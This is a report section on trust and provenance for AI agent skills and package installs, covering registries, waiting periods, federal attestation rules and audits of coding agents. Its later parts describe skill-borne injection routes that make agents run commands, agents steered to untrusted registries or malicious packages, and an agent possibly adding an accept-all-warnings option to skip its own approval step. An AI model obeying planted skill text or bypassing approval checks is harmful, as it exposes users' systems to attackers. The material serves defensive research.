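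Promotion makes more sense when the concern is honest mistakes. If a form-filling skill has handled 500 forms correctly, its user can reasonably stop checking every field. That record is little evidence of whether the skill should be able to make payments, because the skill has never had the chance to misuse them. A record should count towards the permission the skill was using when it earned that record, as it does when Larsen and Moghaddam assign levels to separate skills.

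Demotion should be easier than promotion, because a mistaken demotion usually causes some delay, while a mistaken promotion may lead to lost money or data. In Larsen and Moghaddam's design, a simple program without a language model can lower a level after a serious failure, but only a person can raise it. In Jiang and colleagues' scheme, one safety violation is enough for demotion.

That strict rule can penalize legitimate skills, because a hostile web page can make one misbehave. An outsider could use such a page to get a competitor's skill demoted. Someone has to establish whether the skill or its input caused the violation, though it is still sensible to restrict the skill in the meantime. Demotion also can't undo an email already sent or a payment already made, so the permissions have to limit the damage from the first failure.

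### Decay and updates

SkillFortify lowers scores over time because unmaintained software collects unpatched flaws and falls behind the programs it works with. By default, a score halves in about 69 days. In one simulation, an abandoned skill's score fell from 0.85 to 0.35 in 90 days. But according to the paper, a half-life of 139 days would be closer to what researchers have observed in open-source packages, so the default probably lowers the scores of stable software too quickly.

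The decay also substitutes age for evidence that a user could check directly. A simple skill may need no changes for years, but the decay lowers its score whether or not any of its dependencies has a known flaw. A user can find such a flaw by searching the skill's bill of materials.

The reset is a bigger problem. When the author releases an update, SkillFortify calculates the signals again and restarts the clock. Consider a harmless skill that scored 0.9 and has gone a year without changes. Its score is now

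0.9 × e^(−3.65) ≈ 0.02

which is L0. An attacker buys the project and releases a malicious version that static analysis doesn't catch. If the other signals stay the same, the score returns to 0.9, or L3. The harmless version had the lowest level and the malicious one has the highest. Honest authors also gain from pointless releases, because a perfect skill needs one about every four weeks to stay at L3.

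An update should cast doubt on most earlier evidence about a component's behaviour, because it changes the files that people tested. In Metere's skill scheme, a changed skill needs new verification before the next session. Larsen and Moghaddam are less strict. They let agents revise a skill's instructions but not its trust level, so a skill that a human trusted with full autonomy can keep it after an agent rewrites the text, even though no human has read the new version.

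The most careful rule would tie each level to the artifact's hash and start every new version at a lower level, at least for permissions that could do serious harm. But a release that fixes a security hole would then start with fewer permissions than the version with the hole. The publisher's record can reasonably shorten the review of such a release, but it should count for very little if the account has just changed hands.

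### Waiting before installing a release

Some organisations use time itself as a gate and refuse to install any release until it is a certain number of days old. Package managers such as pnpm can enforce this automatically. If *D* is the time it takes for someone to discover an attack and get the release withdrawn, a waiting period *w* protects the user when

*D* < *w*

Recent attacks give an idea of how long the wait should be. The last two columns are inferences from the dates.

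| Attack | Time before discovery or replacement | Wait of one day | Wait of seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| TanStack | Noticed within about 20 minutes | Protects | Protects |
| dforge-mcp | Malicious version was the latest for about 36 minutes | Probably protects | Probably protects |
| ClawHavoc | Koi disclosed it five days after the first skill and one day after the largest batch | Borderline | Protects only against skills that ClawHub had removed |
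| XZ Utils | About a month | No protection | No protection |

Even a one-day wait would have protected users from two of the fastest attacks, which valid provenance did not stop. Waiting takes little effort and requires no judgement about the publisher. For most users, it probably gives more protection for the effort than any other rule in this section.

Sixty packages from a known account were still available four days after Koi's disclosure of ClawHavoc, so someone who had waited could still have installed one. The waiting rule therefore has to come with a check for withdrawn or reported releases.

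The table also makes waiting periods look more effective than they are, because it can't include attacks that nobody has discovered. An attacker who knows that users wait a week can write code that does nothing harmful for the first ten days. Researchers may still find such code by reading it, but it won't yet have done the damage that usually draws attention.

If everyone waits to adopt new releases, some attacks may go unnoticed, but others can still be caught. Outside researchers found the malicious TanStack releases, and security firms can scan a new release without putting it into production. But Andres Freund found the XZ backdoor because his logins had slowed down, and no scanner had reported it. Waiting works best when some people still run new versions on test machines that hold nothing valuable.

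The main drawback is that fixes arrive late. A seven-day wait leaves a known vulnerability open for another week, and attackers may already be exploiting it. An exception for security fixes solves this only if it requires evidence other than the publisher's description, such as an entry in a public vulnerability database. Otherwise, an attacker could avoid the wait by calling a malicious release an urgent fix.

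Requiring a release to reach a minimum age gives researchers time to examine it, because a release ages only while it is public. ClawHub's old rule that an account had to be a week old didn't do this, since an attacker could create accounts in advance and leave them unused, which gave researchers nothing to examine. The minimum release age has to apply to dependencies too, or a month-old skill may install a package published an hour ago. It doesn't work for remote tools, because their operators can change them without a release.

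### US federal rules on supplier attestations

The US government introduced a uniform requirement for its software suppliers and later withdrew it. In September 2022, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, issued memorandum M-22-18. It required agencies to get a statement from each software supplier that it followed the government's secure development practices. CISA published a standard form for these statements in March 2024.

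These supplier attestations are much broader than attestations about an artifact. A company officer attests to how the company develops software, and the form contains no hash tying that promise to a particular file. The attestation gives the government someone to hold responsible, but it could not have revealed that an attacker had poisoned one release. The form also exempted free, publicly available software, so an agency could have used a free skill from a public marketplace without an attestation.

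A January 2025 executive order would have made the statements machine-readable and had CISA check them, but a June 2025 order removed those plans. In January 2026, OMB rescinded the original requirement in memorandum M-26-05 and told agencies to keep an inventory of their software and hardware and set their own security requirements according to risk. Agencies may still ask suppliers for the old form or an SBOM.

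In principle, this comes closer to matching requirements to risk. An agency can demand more evidence for an agent that issues payments than for one that searches public documents, which the single form did not encourage. But M-26-05 also removed the minimum that every supplier had to meet, and an agency without the staff to judge risk may now ask for very little. Suppliers may also have to meet different requirements for each agency they sell to.

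## Whether registries and agents check the signals

A trust tier protects users only if a person or program checks the signals behind it before a component runs. The author of the pdf-processing skill publishes a signal by putting a signature in the folder, and a registry displays it by showing "signed" beside the skill's name. A program verifies the signature by checking it against the files and the key the user expects, and enforces a rule if it refuses to install the skill when that check fails.

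Any of these steps can happen without the next. For example, Skilldex displays a label but never blocks an installation because of it, and Red Hat's Rossoctl can find a faulty signature on an agent card and still leave the agent running.

### What ClawHub checks

ClawHub rates each new version of a skill as clean, suspicious or malicious, and now also publishes a Skill Card that lists the publisher, the skill's abilities, the scan findings and the source. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub verifies these details itself instead of copying the publisher's description.

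OpenClaw's *Security Audits* distinguishes a skill's audit status, which indicates how users should respond to the findings, from its risk level, which describes how much power the skill has when it works as intended. A skill that publishes posts from a user's account can have a medium risk level without any sign of malice. The page warns that audits are "not a guarantee that a release is risk-free".

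The audit and the skill's source determine what happens at installation. The table is based on *Skills CLI*, OpenClaw's October 2026 documentation for its command-line program.

| Skill | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Community skill with a malicious or blocked status | Refuses to install it |
| Community skill with a "review" outcome | Prints a link to the audit and continues |
| Skill from an official publisher | Skips this check |
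| GitHub-hosted skill still waiting for its scan | Installs it only if the user adds a special option |
| Skill from the outside directory skills.sh | Labels it "Not scanned by ClawHub" |

ClawHub blocks only the worst cases and otherwise relies on someone reading the audit. An agent that installs skills by itself may never open the audit link. But refusing every skill with a suspicious verdict would remove 38% of the marketplace (25,504 skills, by OpenClaw's count in ClawHub's published data), and many of those skills are probably harmless. The audit pages use other labels, such as "review" and "warn", so it isn't clear how many of the suspicious skills would install with only a link to the audit.

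In May 2026, programs had the option of asking ClawHub's search service to leave out suspicious skills, according to OpenClaw's *HTTP API*. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* explains that ClawHub can also respond to severe findings by hiding a publisher's skills until someone reviews them, and that it lifts the hold if the finding was a false alarm.

Users can request ClawHub's verdict on an installed skill with a separate "verify" command. OpenClaw notes that the command reads the stored scan and doesn't start a new one. The result includes a verified source address only if ClawHub's server has traced the skill to a particular commit, so an address that the publisher merely declared doesn't qualify.

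### NVIDIA and the MCP Registry

NVIDIA does most of its checking before it publishes a skill. The first stage of its evaluation includes a security scan and can reject the skill. The second checks whether the catalogue already has a skill that does the same job. In the third, agents attempt a set of tasks with and without the skill, and the difference in their scores measures how much it helps. NVIDIA doesn't consider a skill ready for release unless it improves the results, even if it passes every security check. The author must fix high-risk findings or record why they are acceptable, then complete a skill card and sign the folder.

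The last of the pipeline's eight steps is to ask users, or their automated build systems, to verify the signature before installation, but NVIDIA can't make them do it. A user who skips verification still benefits from the earlier review if the download is genuine, but has no evidence that it is.

The official MCP Registry checks who controls a server's name. Beyond that, Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't work, but they don't remove servers for having security vulnerabilities.

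When the MCP Registry's maintainers remove a server, they mark its entry as deleted and usually leave its description available. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* explains that marketplaces should read the registry's data, perhaps once an hour, and that agents' own programs should use the marketplaces instead of the registry. Until a marketplace picks up the deletion and acts on it, it may still offer a server that the registry has removed for malware.

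### An audit of 1,920 installations

Registries leave much of the checking to whoever installs the component, increasingly an agent. Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, tested whether agents do any of this checking. Shan deposited the full plan, including the main statistical test, eight days before the first trial, so the results could not influence the choice of analysis.

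The audit used six research-software projects, three from high-performance computing and three from quantum computing. Shan made nine copies of each. One had nothing added, and seven carried trust signals, such as a file declaring the project's official channels. In two of those seven, the signature or attestation came from someone the project didn't name, as might happen after a hijacked release. In the ninth copy, the project's descriptions of itself contradicted one another.

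In each trial, an assistant received one copy in an isolated container and a request to install it. Shan used three models: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and a small, locally run Qwen model. Each ran in two harnesses, one that required approval before every command and one that didn't. A script granted every approval. Shan scored the trials from the container's logs and ignored the assistants' own reports.

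| Copy of the project | Trials | Trials in which the assistant opened a signal before deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 384 | 0 |
| SBOM | 192 | 1 |
| Signed release | 192 | 0 |
| Signed release, wrong signer | 192 | 1 |
| Build attestation | 192 | 4 |
| Build attestation, wrong signer | 192 | 0 |
| Declaration of official channels | 192 | 2 |
| All four signals | 192 | 0 |
| Contradictory descriptions | 192 | 1 |

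Assistants opened a signal in time in 9 of the 1,920 trials (0.5%) and never ran a command to verify one. The trials with a wrong signer therefore can't show whether assistants would recognise a forgery, because no assistant in those trials got far enough to see how a forgery differs from a genuine signature.

All nine cases came from Sonnet 5, which opened a signal in 2.5% of its trials. It went on to install the software in six of them, and in the other three it ran out of turns or produced unreadable output. In four more trials, it opened a signal after installing. Asking for approval didn't help, since three of the nine cases came from the harness that did so and six came from the other.

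The planned test found no effect from adding signals (*p* = 0.50), but it had little chance of detecting one because there were so few openings. Across the seven kinds of copy with added signals, the 95% interval for the share of trials with an opening is 0.3% to 1.2%, and its upper limit is more informative than the test result.

### More capable models and what they cost

Shan also planned 216 trials on three stronger models, using only the copies with either no signals or all four. GPT-5.6 opened no signals in 72 trials, and Kimi K2.6 opened a signal in one of 72. Claude Fable 5 opened none in 50 trials, and its other 22 didn't run because the audit had reached its $100 spending limit. Opening none in 50 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to 7%, so the result doesn't establish that Fable 5 checks less often than Sonnet 5.

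| Model | Cost per trial | Trials | Opened a signal before deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | No charge (local) | 1,200 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.014 | 360 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $0.048 | 72 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 | $0.068 | 72 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $0.10 | 360 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $1.00 | 50 | 0 |

Fable 5 cost about 70 times as much per trial as Flash-Lite, and neither opened a signal in time. Shan also divides Sonnet 5's total bill by its nine successes to get $4.11 each. That figure is a poor guide to the price of verification, because it covers whole installation sessions and the model verified nothing in any of them. If the harness ran the check itself, the model wouldn't need to spend tokens deciding to run it.

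### How far the audit's result extends

The assistants installed from a copy already on the machine, whereas an agent usually fetches a package by name from a registry. An assistant might reasonably assume that a user who hands it a folder already trusts it. Checking the signatures would also have given little protection here, because the list of accepted signers was in the same copy. However, nothing suggests that the assistants skipped the check because of its limited value in this setting.

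The container had no network access, so an assistant couldn't consult a public log. It came with only the build tools that pip, Python's package installer, needs to start, so programs for checking signatures may have been missing. A failed attempt to use one should still have appeared in the logs, but Shan found none. Most installation commands failed because they couldn't download other packages, but the audit counted each decision to install even if the installation failed.

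All nine cases came from two of the six projects, so the small differences between signals mean little. The local model finished in about two turns on average, which is hardly enough to inspect the folder. Each harness also used one fixed prompt, so the results don't show whether assistants would check the signals if told to.

### Bad names, bad sources and bad versions

Bagmar and Saraf (2026) provide some evidence on that question in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*. They tested nine combinations of four harnesses and seven models by asking agents to set up projects whose instructions led to an unsafe package. They counted an attack as caught only if the agent avoided or reported the problem before installing anything. The table gives totals across all nine combinations for six of the scenarios.

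| What was wrong | Runs in which the agent caught it |
|---|---|
| An obviously misspelled package name | 268 of 270 (99%) |
| A plausible variant, such as a missing hyphen | 217 of 270 (80%) |
| An untrusted registry on the same computer | 17 of 90 (19%) |
| An untrusted registry on the internet | 30 of 90 (33%) |
| A version with a published vulnerability | 0 of 270 |
| An error message recommending an unrelated package | 90 of 90 |

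Agents detected a wrong name far more often than a wrong source. Bagmar and Saraf suggest this is because models' training data contains many warnings about misspelled packages, while companies routinely give instructions to use an extra registry. This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it.

The harness made a large difference. Claude Opus 4.8 caught the untrusted local registry in all ten runs in Claude Code but in only 9 of 30 in GitHub's Copilot CLI. With the internet registry, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better in Copilot CLI, catching it in all ten runs, compared with none of ten in Claude Code. Bagmar and Saraf attribute the first result to Claude Code's pause before each command and the second to Copilot's security instructions. But the harnesses differ in several ways, so the experiment doesn't establish which feature is responsible. Shan tested an approval step that changed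 only the pause and found no visible benefit, although the rates in that test were too low to rule one out.

Instructions to check for a specific problem helped only with that problem. When three OpenAI models were told to examine package sources, their detection of a hidden registry rose from 0% to 93%, but they still installed a vulnerable version every time. In a separate test, an instruction to check versions raised Sonnet 4.6's refusals from two in ten to ten in ten. So the model could apply its knowledge of vulnerabilities, but it seldom did so during an ordinary setup.

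Some agents, including Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, reported the vulnerable version only after installing it. Opus 4.8 did so in 28 of 30 runs. The user could still replace that version before anyone exploited the flaw. But a malicious package can run its code during installation, in which case a later warning only helps with the clean-up.

### Provenance that only grants permission

A harness could use a component's origin after installation as well as during it. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) examines how eleven open-source agent frameworks treat skills once they are installed. The paper's program, TrustProbe, traces routes by which text in a skill can reach a sensitive operation, such as running a command or changing a file, and then writes skills to test those routes. It confirmed 104 routes on which the skill's author controlled the operation and could cause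 harm.

The frameworks didn't pass along a skill's origin with its text, so when a harness decides whether to run a command, it can't distinguish one the user wanted from one that a stranger's skill supplied. Where frameworks did consult a skill's origin, they used it to grant permission, not to deny it. OpenClaw, for example, has a setting that automatically trusts programs bundled with an installed skill, so they run without the user's approval. ClawHub likewise uses origin to grant official publishers an exemption.

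If origin can only relax the rules, an attacker can get looser rules by stealing a trusted identity. Anonymous skills get the default rules with no added restrictions, so protection against them depends on how strict those defaults are.

The main test used permissive default settings, so Wang and colleagues repeated it with the strictest approval settings that could run unattended. Eight frameworks had such settings. They accounted for 89 of the 104 routes, and 31 of those 89 still worked. Some of the operations ran without any check against the approval rules, while others were checked but fell outside what the rules covered. An administrator who had turned on every protection could easily have believed these routes were closed.

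Skills also had more influence than the same text in a user's message. When the researchers pasted the instructions from the 104 attacks that had worked as skills into the conversation, only 33 worked again. Some frameworks tell the model to follow an installed skill, which probably explains part of the difference. Chance may explain another part, because the researchers retested only attacks that had already worked, and agents don't behave identically each time. All the tests used one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, so other models might resist more of the attacks.

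Blocking the vulnerable routes altogether would break useful skills. Wang and colleagues ran 633 published skills in the frameworks that could load them, and about a quarter of the 2,963 tests used one of these routes, with no suggestion that the skills were malicious. The researchers therefore recommend keeping the skill's origin available until the operation runs, and checking the details of each operation at a point that every route passes through.

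### Enforcement in the harness or package manager

Shan similarly concludes that the harness should verify signals at every installation, because neither the models nor the approval step did so. Bagmar and Saraf built a small check of this kind for Claude Code, which intercepts an installation command before it runs and examines the package's name, age, source and known vulnerabilities. It doesn't verify build provenance or signatures, so it is better evidence for where to put a check than for which signals to require.

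The program caught ten of the eleven attacks it was designed for. It missed the package recommended by an error message, because that package exists on PyPI and looks ordinary. The models caught this attack every time, since their input showed where the suggestion came from. They missed the vulnerable versions, which the program found by looking them up. The two kinds of check therefore work well together. However, the program's developers tested it on their own attacks, and an attacker who knows its rules may find a way around them.

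It also checks only pip's installation commands, so it misses packages installed with other installers. Putting the check in the package manager would cover every harness, as well as people who install packages by hand. But a package manager has no access to the conversation that led to the command, and it doesn't handle remote tools.

The biggest drawback of strict enforcement is that it would exclude many honest projects. In an earlier count of 30 research projects, Shan found two with signed releases, one with an attestation and none with an SBOM. A harness that required signed releases would reject 28 of the 30. A milder rule would reject an unsigned release only if the project had signed its earlier ones. This would catch an attacker who had stolen a publishing password but not the signing identity. It would still have admitted the malicious TanStack packages, which had valid attestations.

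Any automatic check also needs a rule for when it can't run. The MCP Registry confirms that a publisher controls a container image, a program packaged with everything it needs, by looking for a label inside it. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-45781*, before version 1.7.9 the registry skipped this check and accepted the entry if the service hosting the image was limiting requests. One of ClawHub's scanners can't read compiled Python files, so ClawHub takes the safer approach and rejects every skill that contains them until the scanner's maker fixes the problem, according to OpenClaw. A harness that did the same would stop all installations whenever a checking service was down, which many users would find hard to accept.

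Checking packages also produces false alarms. Bagmar and Saraf's name and source checks flagged 5 of the 1,000 most popular packages on PyPI, or 0.5%. At that rate, a developer whose agent installs 350 packages a month, the top of Bloom Security's estimate, would get about two false alarms a month. Less popular packages would probably cause more, particularly because the program also checks a package's age.

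Even a low false-positive rate can make most alarms false. Suppose one in 10,000 packages an agent tries to install is malicious, and the check catches it. If the check also stops about 50 harmless packages, only about one alarm in 51 is real. People who have dismissed dozens of false alarms may well dismiss the real one too. Shan's approval script granted all 4,498 requests it received, like a user who dismisses every alarm.

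OpenClaw makes careless approval a little harder. An administrator can set an installation policy that allows, warns about or blocks a skill. After a warning, the user has to type the skill's name to continue, and the installation stops if nobody is there to answer. Typing the name does not override a block. Another option accepts all of a command's warnings in advance, and is meant for use after someone has reviewed them. An agent with access to the command line could presumably add that option itself, unless the harness reserves it for people.
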